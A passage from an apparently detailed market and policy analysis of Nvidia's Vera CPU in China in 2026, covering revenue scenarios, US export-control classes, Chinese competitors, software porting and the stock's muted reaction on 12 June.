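AI agents were a more lasting source of demand. TrendForce's *AI Inference Era* (2026) described clusters for running AI models as moving from one CPU for every eight GPUs towards one for one. IDC raised its forecast for servers without accelerators, citing the same kinds of work, but it described additional demand for standard x86 machines, which would not necessarily mean more demand for Nvidia's Arm CPUs.

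A Chinese company that ordered a Vera on 12 June and received it in August would have waited seven to eleven weeks, far less than Intel's longest delays and about the same as AMD's in February. But Intel's longest delays were for older Xeons, which companies tend to buy for ordinary servers running existing x86 software. Companies that need more of those servers can't easily use Vera instead. The shortage helped Nvidia more with customers planning new clusters for agents, because they had a freer choice of processor.

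Nvidia also faced some of the same constraints as AMD, because TSMC makes Vera too and each rack needs a huge amount of memory. The shortage helped Nvidia find buyers but also made it harder to supply them.

### China's server CPU market

China's spending on server CPUs limits what Vera could have earned there, at least in its first year. Good figures are hard to find. BestHub's *Why China’s Server CPU Market Is Set to Explode by 2027* values the market at about 460 billion yuan (about $64 billion), apparently for 2024. That is about twice the estimated $30 billion market for x86 server CPUs worldwide.

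The figure is probably ten times too high because a translator read the Chinese unit 亿 (100 million) as "billion." The corrected value would be 46 billion yuan, or about $6.4 billion.

A separate rough calculation gives nearly the same result. China accounts for more than 20% of Intel's revenue, according to RTÉ, and 20% of a $30 billion world market is $6 billion. The close match is partly luck, because Intel's figure covers both PC and server chips, and China's share of all server CPU sales may differ from its share of Intel's revenue. Still, about $6 billion a year is far more believable than $64 billion.

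BestHub also breaks the Chinese market down by supplier. Intel has 64%, AMD 13%, other x86 vendors 6% and Arm chips 17%, mainly from the Chinese companies Huawei and Phytium. If these shares are right, US companies held over three-quarters of the market, worth nearly $5 billion a year. That is the business Nvidia could most plausibly have competed for. Arm's 17% is a mixed sign, because it means that much Chinese server software already runs on Arm, but also that China has its own suppliers of Arm servers.

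At $6.4 billion a year, China would spend about $3.2 billion in the half-year from August to January. Nvidia would need nearly a third of that market to sell $1 billion of Vera, and about four-fifths to sell $2.6 billion.

Those proportions overstate the difficulty somewhat. The market had grown since 2024, and prices had risen. Revenue from racks also includes memory, which statistics on CPU sales leave out. If processors account for half the price of a rack, $2.6 billion in rack sales includes $1.3 billion in CPUs, or about 40% of the half-year market. Chinese companies also buy servers for data centres abroad, where the first Veras were supposed to go, and an estimate of the market inside China may not include those purchases.

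Nvidia was similarly bold in its worldwide forecast. It expected $20 billion from a product that had just gone on sale, in a market where the two established suppliers together took in perhaps $30 billion a year. The forecast makes sense only if AI agents were creating a lot of new spending on CPUs. Chinese companies were building agents too, so some of that spending would have come from them.

### Scenarios for fiscal 2027

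The scenarios below rise from the one plan Reuters described to one in which China buys Vera as readily as it bought Intel's chips. The last three apply a percentage to Nvidia's $20 billion. The table compares each result with three measures of lost China revenue: two quarters of H20 sales at the last normal rate ($9.2 billion), the fall in annual China revenue from its peak ($10.5 billion), and the lowest estimate of the shortfall against Huang's $50 billion opportunity ($30 billion a year).

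| Scenario | Vera revenue from China | Share of two quarters of H20 sales | Share of the fall from the peak | Share of the $30 billion shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The planned test order | $12 million | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.04% |
| Ten such orders | $120 million | 1.3% | 1.1% | 0.4% |
| 5.6% of $20 billion | $1.1 billion | 12% | 11% | 4% |
| 13% of $20 billion | $2.6 billion | 28% | 25% | 9% |
| 20% of $20 billion | $4.0 billion | 43% | 38% | 13% |

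The H20 is the fairest comparison for fiscal 2027, because Chinese customers could receive Vera in only two quarters of that year. A remark by Ben Reitzes of Melius Research on the May call supports the estimate of how large the loss of H20 sales was. He said that Nvidia's data-centre business outside China had grown by about 120% in a year, while Nvidia reported 92% growth for its data-centre business overall. If data-centre sales in China were close to zero in the latest quarter, the two rates imply sales there of about $5 billion a year earlier, close to the $4.6 billion in H20 sales that Nvidia reported for the year-earlier quarter.

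A cautious start might have meant ten test orders. About ten Chinese companies had US licences for the H200, which is a rough guide to the number of large buyers. If each had ordered 300 servers, Nvidia would have earned $120 million.

**The 5.6% scenario** uses China's share of all Nvidia revenue in the quarter to April 2026. It produces just over $1 billion, so the German claim was not absurd as a guess, though nobody at Nvidia had given such a figure for China. But the percentage is a poor guide to CPU demand, since it is low mainly because of lost GPU sales.

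**The 13% scenario** is based on fiscal 2025, when Nvidia could still sell the H20 freely and billed 13.1% of its revenue to customers in China. Measured by customers' headquarters, the share was 19.2%, close to the 20% in the last scenario. Both figures date from a time when Chinese companies badly wanted Nvidia's GPUs and had few good alternatives. For CPUs, they could choose among Intel, AMD and several Chinese suppliers if they were willing to wait.

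**The 20% scenario** assumes Nvidia is already as well established in China as Intel. Intel has sold server chips there for decades, and its customers' software runs on x86. A new supplier would be very unlikely to match that share within six months, even if the Chinese government did not object.

The evidence available in June suggested that Vera's China revenue in fiscal 2027 would most likely fall between the value of the ten test orders and $1 billion, probably nearer the lower end. The only known buyer wanted to test first, and little time remained in the fiscal year for larger orders. To reach $1 billion, at least one big cloud company would have had to skip testing and order dozens of racks.

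### Later years

Vera had better prospects after January 2027, when customers would have finished their tests and Nvidia expected to be making more chips. GF forecast 4.2 million CPUs for fiscal 2028, three and a half times its figure for fiscal 2027. If Vera's revenue in China had grown at the same rate from $1.1 billion, it would have reached about $3.9 billion.

Vera could not have replaced the H20's revenue in China in 2026, even if every Chinese buyer had switched to it. Matching H20 sales of $4.6 billion a quarter would have required $18.4 billion a year from Vera, almost three times what the whole country was spending on server CPUs. Doubling that spending to allow for memory and other parts of a rack would still leave the market below $18.4 billion.

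Vera could have earned about $18 billion a year in China only if the world market reached something like the $200 billion that Nvidia was describing. If China made up a fifth of that market, it would spend $40 billion a year, and Nvidia would need 46% of that spending. Intel has a larger share of the Chinese market today, so that share is not impossible. But earning that much would require the world market to grow sevenfold, China to keep its share of it, and Nvidia to overtake most of its rivals in a country that was trying to buy fewer American chips.

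All these amounts are also gross, meaning they don't subtract lost sales to other customers. As with GPUs, sales in China would have replaced some of those sales while supply was short, and Huang did not expect the shortage to end during Vera's lifetime.

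## What could keep Chinese companies from buying Vera?

US law was probably the smallest obstacle. Vera is well below the performance limits that blocked sales of Nvidia's GPUs, so most private Chinese companies could probably buy it without an export licence. The Chinese government could do far more to limit sales, and it was already steering state bodies away from foreign CPUs. Customers also had to make their software run on a new kind of processor, and fiscal 2027 left too little time for that.

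### The US performance limits

The US Commerce Department sorts products into export classes, each with its own code. AI chips fall under class 3A090 and servers containing them under 4A090. The present limits for 3A090 come from the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), a rule by the department's export-control agency, known as BIS. They rest mainly on a measure called total processing performance, or TPP:

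TPP = 2 × (trillions of multiply-and-add operations per second) × (bits per operation)

The 2 is there because one multiply-and-add counts as two operations. Including the number of bits stops a chip from scoring higher just because it works with shorter numbers. A GPU that does twice as many operations at 8 bits as at 16 has the same TPP either way.

A data-centre chip needs a licence for China at 4,800 TPP or more. It can also need one at 1,600 TPP or more if its performance per square millimetre of silicon is high enough. No processor below 1,600 TPP falls under 3A090.

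Vera's TPP has a rough ceiling of about 1,100. Each of its 88 cores has six arithmetic units that handle 128 bits at a time. The ceiling generously assumes that every unit performs 32 multiply-and-adds on 8-bit numbers in every cycle at 4 gigahertz, which comes to about 68 trillion a second for the whole chip.

| | TPP | Memory bandwidth |
|---|---|---|
| Vera | At most about 1,100 (estimate) | 1.2 terabytes per second |
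| H20 | About 2,400 | 4.0 terabytes per second |
| H200 | About 15,800 | 4.8 terabytes per second |
| Upper limits for case-by-case licensing since January 2026 | 21,000 | 6.5 terabytes per second |

The last row comes from the Bureau of Industry and Security rule that made the H200 licences possible. Chips below both limits get a case-by-case review. So even if Vera did need a licence, its application would start from a much better position than one for the H200.

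The rules classify each chip separately. A rack of 256 Veras has a combined TPP of perhaps 280,000, but it is not a 4A090 server because none of its chips is a 3A090 chip.

### Vera's own classification

A server CPU this fast would normally fall under 3A991, a much looser class for chips that exceed modest limits, such as 8 trillion operations a second. Intel puts its Xeons in 5A992, which covers mass-market products with encryption. Neither class requires a licence for an ordinary commercial sale to China.

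Companies usually classify their own products, though they can ask the Bureau of Industry and Security for a ruling. Nvidia lets customers look up its classifications by part number on its *Export Regulations* page but does not guarantee that they are correct. Neither Reuters nor The Next Web gave a classification for Vera in June.

Read literally, the April 2025 letter that stopped H20 sales to China might also cover Vera, because it applied to other chips with the H20's memory or interconnect bandwidth. Vera's memory is far too slow to qualify, but Nvidia gives the speed of the CPU's link to neighbouring chips as 1.8 terabytes per second, twice the H20's 900 gigabytes per second.

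Nvidia presumably concluded that the H20 letter did not cover Vera, since it was telling customers they could order. The letter was evidently aimed at chips that run AI models, and a fast link does not make a CPU one of those. But the letter came without public notice and took effect immediately, so a Chinese buyer planning several years of purchases could not rule out another.

### Buyers and uses that still needed a licence

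Some Chinese customers need a US licence to buy almost any American product. They are on the Entity List, the US government's list of organisations it considers a security risk, which includes Huawei and Inspur, China's largest server maker. Nvidia could not ship Veras to Inspur to build into servers for Alibaba or ByteDance without a licence. Otherwise, it would have had to use other manufacturers, of which there are plenty.

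The same restrictions may soon apply to companies at least half owned by listed organisations, under a September 2025 rule. Washington suspended the rule that November, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolonged the suspension until 10 January 2027. If the suspension ends then, Nvidia will have to check its customers' owners more closely for the last three weeks of its fiscal year.

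Sales to military users, or for military purposes, also need a licence, and the looser chip classes are no exception.

The US export control most likely to apply to a big Vera order is the one on supercomputers. It requires a licence for chips, including ordinary CPUs, that the seller knows will go into a supercomputer in China. The rules define a supercomputer as a system that can do 100,000 trillion 64-bit operations per second within 41,600 cubic feet, roughly a room 17 metres square with a 4-metre ceiling. On the same generous assumptions as before, one Vera does about 8.4 trillion, so it would take about 12,000 of them, or 47 full racks, to reach that threshold.

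Those racks would cost about $470 million, so no test order comes near the limit. But $1 billion of rack sales means a hundred racks. If one or two companies bought most of them and each put its racks at a single site in China, Nvidia's lawyers would have had to ask whether each site was one "system". A buyer could avoid the problem by spreading the racks over several buildings or putting them outside China.

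### Beijing's preference for Chinese chips

China had been pushing foreign CPUs out of the state sector for years before Vera. In December 2023, a government testing centre published a list of processors it considered "safe and reliable", all of them Chinese designs, and under new purchasing guidelines, government offices were to follow the list. A few months later, the press reported that officials had told the state telecom carriers to replace foreign processors in their networks by 2027. State-owned companies had a similar deadline for replacing foreign software.

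In late 2025 the government reportedly also told data centres with state funding to use only Chinese AI chips. The instruction was about accelerators and did not name CPUs, but an operator that had just removed its Nvidia GPUs was unlikely to order Nvidia CPUs.

These measures ruled out sales to government offices, the carriers and most state-owned companies. They left the private internet companies as possible customers for Nvidia. Those companies are the biggest buyers of AI servers, and they were still buying Intel and AMD chips in 2026. This suggests that Beijing objected to particular users buying foreign CPUs but had not banned the chips altogether.

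It is harder to say whether Beijing would be as relaxed about an Nvidia CPU. The Reuters report carried by ARY News contained no comment from Chinese officials on Vera. Beijing has good reason to treat Vera differently from the H200. Chinese companies are far behind in AI accelerators and need a protected market to catch up, whereas CPUs were scarce and the shortage was holding back Chinese data centres too.

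The precedent that should have worried Nvidia most is the RTX Pro 6000D, a workstation-class GPU that it made for China and could sell without a US licence. In September 2025 the Chinese internet regulator reportedly told ByteDance, Alibaba and others to stop testing and ordering it. Some had planned to buy tens of thousands and had begun trials with server makers. One private instruction can therefore stop sales of a product even when US rules allow it and large customers are testing it. Vera was at an earlier stage than that in June 2026.

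### Moving software from x86 to Arm

One of the Reuters sources had raised software compatibility as a problem. How serious it is depends on what the customer wants to run.

Programs written in Python or Java need little change, because the same code runs on any processor that has the right version of the language installed. Programs in C, C++ or Go need recompiling, which is often easy. The trouble comes from the exceptions:

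- Some programs contain instructions written by hand for x86, usually in the parts where speed matters most.
- Arm processors may reorder memory operations in ways that x86 processors do not, so a program with several threads can have a hidden bug that appears only after the move.
- A company cannot recompile commercial software for which it has no source code. It has to wait for the supplier or run the program through a slow translator.

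Google reported in late 2025 that it had made about 30,000 of its own programs run on both x86 and Arm. Its engineers had expected to struggle with differences between the processors, but they spent more of their time on old build and release systems and on tests that had come to depend on x86 machines. This suggests that moving software to Arm is less difficult than they expected, but still a lot of work.

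Most of the tools AI agents use, such as compilers, databases and web browsers, have had Arm versions for years. But a laboratory that trains coding models also keeps thousands of prepared environments in which the model tries to fix a program and then runs the tests. Many exist only for x86, including the prebuilt ones for SWE-bench, a widely used set of coding tasks. Someone has to rebuild them for Arm and check that every test still gives the same result, because a test that fails due to the switch can train the model to avoid a correct fix.

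Arm chips already had about a sixth of China's server CPU market, and Alibaba has rented out servers with an Arm CPU of its own design for years. A company like Alibaba might take weeks to try Vera, while one that runs only x86 would need many months before it could move important workloads.

Software that a company has moved to Arm will mostly run on Huawei's CPUs as well, so the work would not be wasted if Vera were banned. This lowers the risk of trying Vera, but it also means Nvidia would be helping to prepare its customers for a Chinese competitor.

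### Working with Chinese AI chips

The same source also said that workloads built around domestic AI chips were difficult to migrate. By 2026, many Chinese companies were running models on accelerators from Huawei and other local suppliers because they could not get Nvidia's.

Vera's main advantage as a CPU for accelerators is its fast link to Nvidia's GPUs. With a Huawei Ascend chip, it would have to use PCI Express, the standard connection for add-in cards, which any Intel or AMD server also offers. The accelerator's maker would also have to supply and test drivers for Vera, and Huawei has no reason to hurry. Its large CloudMatrix 384 system already combines 384 Ascend chips with 192 of its own Kunpeng CPUs on Huawei's own network, and has no place for another company's processor.

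A rack of CPUs for agents does not need to be that close to the accelerators, though. The model sends out a short command and gets back some text, and ordinary Ethernet is fast enough for that. An extra millisecond on the network hardly matters when an agent's test suite takes ten seconds to run. A Chinese company could therefore leave its Ascend systems unchanged and put Vera racks in the next hall. The objection is strong against Vera as the host CPU inside a Chinese AI server, but fairly weak against the standalone racks that Nvidia most wanted to sell.

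### Chinese server CPUs

Amir (2026), in *Nvidia desperately wants to sell its latest Vera CPU to China*, named Huawei, along with AMD and Intel, as the companies Vera had to beat. Huawei was the strongest of several Chinese suppliers.

| CPU | Designer | Instruction set | Cores | Main attraction for a Chinese buyer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vera | Nvidia | Arm | 88 | Fast cores and memory |
| Kunpeng 920 | Huawei | Arm | Up to 64 | Works with Huawei's AI chips |
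| Kunpeng 950 | Huawei | Arm | Up to 192 | Huawei's successor, planned for 2026 |
| Yitian 710 | Alibaba | Arm | 128 | Already in use in Alibaba's cloud |
| Tengyun S5000C | Phytium | Arm | Up to 64 | Suits government buyers |
| C86-4G | Hygon | x86 | Up to 64 | Runs existing x86 software |
| KH-50000 | Zhaoxin | x86 | 96 | Runs existing x86 software |
| 3C6000 | Loongson | LoongArch | Up to 64 | Owes nothing to foreign instruction sets |

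Core counts are a poor guide to speed. Loongson itself compared the 3C6000 with Intel server chips from 2021. The Kunpeng 920 dates from 2019 and has less than a fifth of Vera's memory bandwidth. Speed matters for agents because each one occupies a core while somebody waits for the answer. For that work, Vera was very likely well ahead of any Chinese CPU a company could buy in quantity in mid-2026, though the Kunpeng 950 might narrow the gap.

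Hygon may have been the tougher rival, even though its cores are slower. Its chips are based on a design it licensed from AMD, so a company short of Xeons can run its existing software on them with little work. State buyers cannot choose Vera anyway, so Hygon's slower speed does not matter for those sales.

The Chinese suppliers' main weakness is manufacturing. Huawei lost access to TSMC in 2020 and depends on Chinese factories, where CPUs and AI chips compete for scarce advanced production lines. TSMC made Alibaba's Yitian 710, but US rules have made it difficult to produce a successor. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) amended a rule under which manufacturers must presume that an advanced chip is a restricted AI chip unless they have specific grounds to think otherwise. Approved designers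 such as Nvidia can vouch for their own chips, but Chinese designers cannot. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a guide by the law firm Morrison Foerster, reports that Washington removed some of the other ways around the presumption in November 2026. US export controls therefore made Vera more attractive in China by holding back its competitors, but also gave Beijing more reason to protect those competitors.

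### Why clients planned to test abroad first

A source told Reuters that clients would first test Vera in "their overseas data centres" but gave no reason. Reuters did not say whether the 300 planned servers would go to those data centres, though Tom's Hardware assumed they would.

US law does not explain the choice very well. The limits on AI chips apply to Chinese buyers abroad as well as in China, and those buyers mostly need no licence for CPUs in either place.

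Chinese policy is a better explanation. Servers that never enter China don't need Chinese customs approval and are less likely to draw an official's attention. The H200 later followed a similar pattern. Beijing let some in, but most of the permitted chips had to stay outside the mainland.

Chinese companies probably also had a technical reason to start testing Vera abroad. They have their most modern Nvidia GPUs at their foreign sites and the sites they rent. Their software there already uses Nvidia's tools, and engineers can test Vera next to the hardware Nvidia designed it for. Starting at home would have been much harder because they would have been testing it with Chinese accelerators.

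Nvidia counts sales by the location of the customer's headquarters, so where Chinese companies installed the CPUs made no difference to its accounts. It did affect how much Nvidia could sell, because most of these companies' servers and users are in China. Success abroad would not have settled whether China would approve Vera.

### The November 2026 rule on remote access

On 16 November 2026 the US government released a rule aimed at these foreign sites. Until then, a Chinese company that could not buy an advanced GPU could legally rent one abroad. BIS had said in 2009 and again in 2014 that providing computing power over a network was not an export, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

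A supplier now needs a licence if it knows that its advanced chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China or certain other countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) calls the chips "advanced SI" items, using the Trump administration's term for AI. Data centres that already had such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. Operators must also find out who their customers are and who owns them, which ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) described as identifying end users.

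The Bureau of Industry and Security's remote-access rule does not cover servers containing only Vera chips, provided that Vera is below the 3A090 limits. The agency's press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), refers to "chips and servers", but according to Morrison Foerster the rule covers only 3A090 chips other than memory, 4A090 servers, and products from other classes that reach the same performance, along with related software and technology. The new licence requirement for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil applies to the same kind of chip, so it excludes Vera-only servers on the same condition.

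Even if CPUs did count, the planned test order would be too small to trigger the rule, which applies above a combined 12 million TPP at one data centre or several linked ones. Reaching that level would take about 760 H200s or around 11,000 Veras. The test order is for 600 Veras, roughly 5% of the threshold.

The indirect effect could be much larger. Chinese companies wanted Vera to run the tools that agents use, but the agents' models run on GPUs. If a data centre in Malaysia loses its licence to serve a Chinese company with GPUs, the company has little reason to put Vera racks there. The rule exempts recommender systems like those of online shops and social media, so ByteDance could still rent GPUs to choose videos for TikTok. However, that work does not need a rack of CPUs built for agents.

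A Chinese company can't avoid this by owning the site, because it still needs a licence to buy the GPUs. TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* described how Megaspeed, which built data centres across Southeast Asia with billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips, sold the capacity to Chinese internet companies. The rule's main goal was to shut down that kind of business.

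This affects follow-up orders, which would have been due around when the rule came out. It could not have influenced a customer deciding in June.

### The 51% condition

By then, Nvidia had reportedly introduced its own limit. In early November, Udinmwen (2026) wrote in *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits* that the company was requiring foreign cloud providers to earn at least 51% of their revenue outside China.

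This is drastic for a provider that depends on Chinese tenants. Suppose a provider has $100 million in revenue, $80 million of it from Chinese companies. To keep all of them, it would have to increase its other business from $20 million to about $83 million. Otherwise, it would have to cut its Chinese business to about $19 million.

The condition could apply to CPU-only sites that the US rule does not cover, because it depends on the provider's revenue, which includes rent for Vera servers. If Nvidia counts all of that revenue, a provider close to the limit would turn away a Chinese customer who wanted only CPUs, to avoid risking its supply of GPUs. It would rather use its Chinese allowance for GPU rentals, which bring in more money.

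The condition probably did not affect data centres that Chinese companies owned abroad, which is what "their overseas data centres" most naturally means. It applies to foreign cloud providers, and Nvidia could hardly invite Alibaba to order Vera while requiring it to earn most of its revenue outside China. Sales for data centres that Chinese companies rented abroad were still at risk.

### Whether the obstacles were decisive

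An optimist in June could reasonably have answered each objection and argued that the obstacles would delay sales by two or three quarters without much reducing them in the end. US law let Nvidia sell the chip. The private internet companies were free to buy foreign CPUs and bought them every month, and several already used Arm. They could start abroad, where Beijing was unlikely to interfere, and with agent software, which is easier to move than a bank's old databases. The CPU shortage gave them a reason to make the effort, and Chinese suppliers could not make up the shortfall.

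The easiest sales, to overseas sites, new agent clusters and a handful of private companies, were enough for test orders and perhaps tens of millions of dollars in revenue. To reach $1 billion, Nvidia needed large deployments inside China, which depended on the Chinese government continuing to say nothing about Vera. A company about to spend $500 million on racks will want a clearer assurance than that, especially after what happened with the RTX Pro 6000D. Intel and AMD had less to fear from a ban, because their chips were already in use throughout China and removing them would have hurt Chinese companies immediately. Nobody in China depended on Vera yet, so banning it would have had almost no downside for Beijing.

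The delay from moving software to Vera was probably enough to keep Chinese companies from buying it in fiscal 2027, since little time was left for tests and follow-up orders. For later years, engineers could solve the remaining problems, but that would help only if Beijing treated Vera as another foreign CPU rather than as an Nvidia product.

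## Did the news move Nvidia's stock?

The news probably did not move Nvidia's stock by any amount an outsider could measure. Nvidia was up 0.62% in US premarket trading on 12 June, but futures on the main share indexes had risen about as much. The gain had disappeared by the time the market opened, and the stock closed 0.16% higher, its smallest daily move in five weeks.

### 12 June in New York time

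Reuters had published its report by 2:26 a.m. New York time, when the copy that China Economic Review links to was archived. ARY News had reposted the text by 2:47. Investors had more than an hour to read it before premarket trading, the low-volume early session in US shares, began at 4:00.

| Time | Event | Nvidia's price | Change from the previous close |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 June, 4:00 p.m. | Regular session closes | $204.87 | – |
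| 12 June, by 2:26 a.m. | Reuters report is out | – | – |
| 3:59 a.m. | wallstreetONLINE writes of a "Milliardengeschäft" | – | – |
| 4:00 a.m. | Premarket trading begins | – | – |
| 4:19 a.m. | Malik's article appears | About $205.50 | +0.3% |
| About 6:00 a.m. | Price in the Webull article | $206.13 | +0.62% |
| 9:30 a.m. | Regular session opens | $204.86 | 0.0% |
| 4:00 p.m. | Regular session closes | $205.19 | +0.16% |

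The opening and closing prices come from the data site StatMuse (2026). The Webull article gives two premarket figures, "nearly 1%" in its first sentence and 0.62% at the end, probably recorded at different times. A gain of 1% would have put the stock at about $206.90. It briefly traded higher than that, at $207.07, during the regular session, but also fell to $203.44.

If investors had thought the Vera news was important, most of the reaction should have come in the first few minutes after 4:00, since the report was already out. The stock was up only 0.3% at that point. Its gain then doubled without further news about Vera and disappeared by 9:30, which looks more like ordinary drift than a reaction to the Vera news.

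Some early buyers may have misunderstood the news. Malik, writing for small investors, called Vera an "AI accelerator" and the successor to Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which are GPUs. A reader could have concluded that Nvidia was about to sell its newest GPUs in China, which would have been far bigger news.

Trading was also unusually light on 12 June, when about 112 million Nvidia shares changed hands, the fewest on any day between 15 May and 22 June. *NVIDIA (NASDAQ:NVDA) Trading Up 2.2%* (Walen, 2026) gives the average as about 172 million. Investors usually trade more when they learn something that changes their view of a company.

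Nvidia's stock showed little sign of a delayed reaction the following week. The table compares Nvidia with AMD, using AMD's prices from StatMuse (2026). US markets were closed on 19 June for a public holiday.

| Date | Nvidia's close | Nvidia | AMD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 June | $204.87 | +2.2% | +8.0% |
| 12 June | $205.19 | +0.2% | +4.7% |
| 15 June | $212.45 | +3.5% | +7.0% |
| 16 June | $207.41 | −2.4% | −7.3% |
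| 17 June | $204.65 | −1.3% | +1.0% |
| 18 June | $210.69 | +3.0% | +4.9% |

Nvidia's 3.5% gain on Monday 15 June is weak evidence of a late response to Vera, because AMD rose twice as much. By Wednesday Nvidia was 22 cents below its price before the Reuters report. It recovered on Thursday in a general chip rally. Reuters' *Wall Street rises as chip stocks rally, Iran deal eases inflation concerns* (2026) linked that day's gains to an interim agreement between the United States and Iran.

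### The abnormal return

A stock can rise on good news simply because everything else is rising. To separate the two, economists estimate an abnormal return, the part of a stock's move that the move of the whole market does not explain:

abnormal return = actual return − (α + β × market return)

Beta (β) is how far the stock usually moves, in percent, when the market moves 1%. Alpha (α) is the stock's average daily return when the market does not move, and it is small enough to ignore for a single day. Researchers normally estimate both from several months of daily returns before the event. They then compare the abnormal return on the day with the stock's usual unexplained moves to see whether it is unusually large.

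At around 6:00 a.m. Nvidia was up 0.62%, Nasdaq futures 0.55% and S&P 500 futures 0.70%, according to Webull. If Nvidia moves one for one with the market, its abnormal return was practically zero, at +0.07% (0.62 − 0.55) against the Nasdaq and −0.08% (0.62 − 0.70) against the S&P 500.

Nvidia usually moves more than the market, however. On 5 June it fell 6.2%, while the Nasdaq fell 4.2% and the S&P 500 2.6%, according to WTOP's *How major US stock indexes fared Friday 6/5/2026* (2026). Those falls imply a beta of about 1.5 against the Nasdaq and 2.4 against the S&P 500. The gains of 18 June give similar ratios, 1.5 and 2.7. On 11 June the ratios were only 0.9 and 1.3, because Nvidia lagged behind other chip stocks. Three days are far too few for a proper estimate, and each had its own news, but a beta between 1 and 2 seems reasonable.

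The table shows the abnormal return for three values of beta. The closing figures use the index gains in the Associated Press's *How major US stock indexes fared Friday 6/12/2026* (2026).

| Time and benchmark | Nvidia | Market | β = 1 | β = 1.5 | β = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6:00 a.m., Nasdaq futures | +0.62% | +0.55% | +0.07% | −0.21% | −0.48% |
| 6:00 a.m., S&P 500 futures | +0.62% | +0.70% | −0.08% | −0.43% | −0.78% |
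| Close, Nasdaq Composite | +0.16% | +0.31% | −0.15% | −0.30% | −0.46% |
| Close, S&P 500 | +0.16% | +0.50% | −0.34% | −0.59% | −0.84% |

Only one of the twelve results is positive, and it is tiny. Using "nearly 1%" instead of 0.62% would raise the abnormal return against Nasdaq futures to at most +0.45% with a beta of 1 and +0.18% with a beta of 1.5. But that gain was also gone by the opening bell.

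Nvidia is part of both indexes, so its own gain accounts for some of their rise. It makes up roughly 8% of the S&P 500, and at that weight its premarket gain contributed only about 0.05 percentage points of the index's 0.70% rise. Excluding Nvidia would barely change the results.

The negative figures do not show that investors disliked the news, because Nvidia's price was moving far more than this on ordinary days. Between 18 May and 11 June, its typical daily move, up or down, was about 1.6%, and the standard deviation of its daily returns was 2.7%. An abnormal return would have to be several percent to be confidently told from noise, which for Nvidia is a change in value of well over $100 billion. This test would not detect a Vera business in China worth $20 billion to shareholders, even if investors had priced it in perfectly.

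### What a 0.62% gain was worth

Nvidia was worth about $5 trillion, so a gain of 0.62% added about $30 billion. 郑 (2026) reported in *科技股现抛售潮，英伟达市值失守5万亿美元，甲骨文盘后跳水超7%* that Nvidia's market value had dropped below $5 trillion on 10 June, when the stock fell 3.7%. The stock recovered about half of that loss on 11 June.

A share price reflects profits over many years. Webull put Nvidia's price at 31.4 times its annual earnings. At that ratio, $30 billion of market value corresponds to about $1 billion in additional profit every year.

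For the quarter to July, analysts expected earnings of $2.06 a share on revenue of $91.7 billion. With about 24 billion shares, that works out to a profit of roughly 55 cents on each dollar of revenue. At that margin, Nvidia would need about $1.8 billion in additional sales a year to earn another $1 billion. It would need more if it sold mainly full racks, because of the cost of memory.

So $30 billion would not have been an absurd value for Vera in China if the business had succeeded and lasted. Sales of $1.1 billion a year, the level implied by China's share of Nvidia's revenue in early 2026, would have produced about $600 million in profit. At 31.4 times earnings, that profit would have been worth $19 billion, or about 0.4% of Nvidia's market value. If Nvidia had received only ten test orders of 300 servers a year, the same calculation gives $2 billion, or 8 cents a share.

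Both values are probably too high. A multiple of 31.4 suits a business that investors expect to keep growing, but either government could have ended Vera sales in China at short notice. Neither value is reduced for the sales to other customers that Chinese orders would have displaced. Investors also knew part of the news already from what Nvidia and Huang had said in March and May, and only the start of orders and the August date were new.

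### Oil, Iran and SpaceX

The main news for investors that day was about Iran and unrelated to Vera. On Thursday, President Trump had called off planned strikes on the country and said a deal might be close. A deal could reopen the Strait of Hormuz to oil tankers, and Brent crude fell 3.4% on Friday to $87.33 a barrel, as Newsday (2026) reported. Cheaper oil reduces inflation, which makes higher interest rates less likely and helps the shares of fast-growing companies.

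This news also came early enough to affect premarket trading. By 3:25 a.m. New York time, wallstreetONLINE had reported Trump's talk of a signing and the falling oil price. Asian markets had already risen to catch up with Thursday's gains in New York, with South Korea's main index up 4.6% and Japan's 2.8%.

The Webull article attributed Nvidia's rise mainly to investors moving back into large technology companies, and mentioned Vera only as "adding to the positive sentiment".

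SpaceX, which also owns the AI company xAI, began trading the same day in the largest stock market listing in history. It rose 19.2% to close at $161.11 a share, valuing the company at $2.1 trillion, according to *Live updates from SpaceX IPO debut* (Gioino, 2026). SpaceX started trading after the premarket session, so its rise cannot explain Nvidia's early gain, though anticipation of the listing may have helped.

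The SpaceX listing could also have hidden a positive reaction to Vera. Joaquim (2026) reported in *US Stocks Extend Rebound on Thursday* that small investors had placed orders for more than $100 billion of SpaceX shares. Some may have sold Nvidia shares to pay for them. But heavy selling would have raised trading volume, and Nvidia's volume that day was its lowest in weeks.

Other AI stocks were mixed. CoreWeave, which rents out Nvidia GPUs, gained 5% after learning that it would join the Nasdaq 100 index, while the memory maker Micron lost 1.4%. Bond yields rose slightly because a survey showed that American consumers were less gloomy than economists had feared, and higher yields tend to hurt expensive technology shares.

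### Intel and AMD

Intel and AMD shares both rose much more than Nvidia's that day, though they should have fallen if investors had seen Vera as a serious threat in China. AMD closed up 4.7%, and Intel gained 6.5%, according to Fund Library's *Intel Corporation (INTC : NSD)* (2026). Intel's gain added about $38 billion to its market value, while Nvidia, eight times as large, added about $8 billion.

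On Thursday, Bank of America upgraded Intel because of soaring CPU orders, and the stock jumped 9%. Friday's gain was probably a continuation of that move rather than a reaction to anything Nvidia did. Neither Intel nor AMD reacted much to the Reuters report overnight. Intel opened only 0.4% higher and AMD 2.3% higher, and most of their gains came later in the day.

Large moves were also normal for Intel's stock, which rose or fell by at least 6.5% on eight of the 29 trading days between 4 May and 12 June. The effect of a small loss of expected sales in China would be impossible to detect among moves that large.

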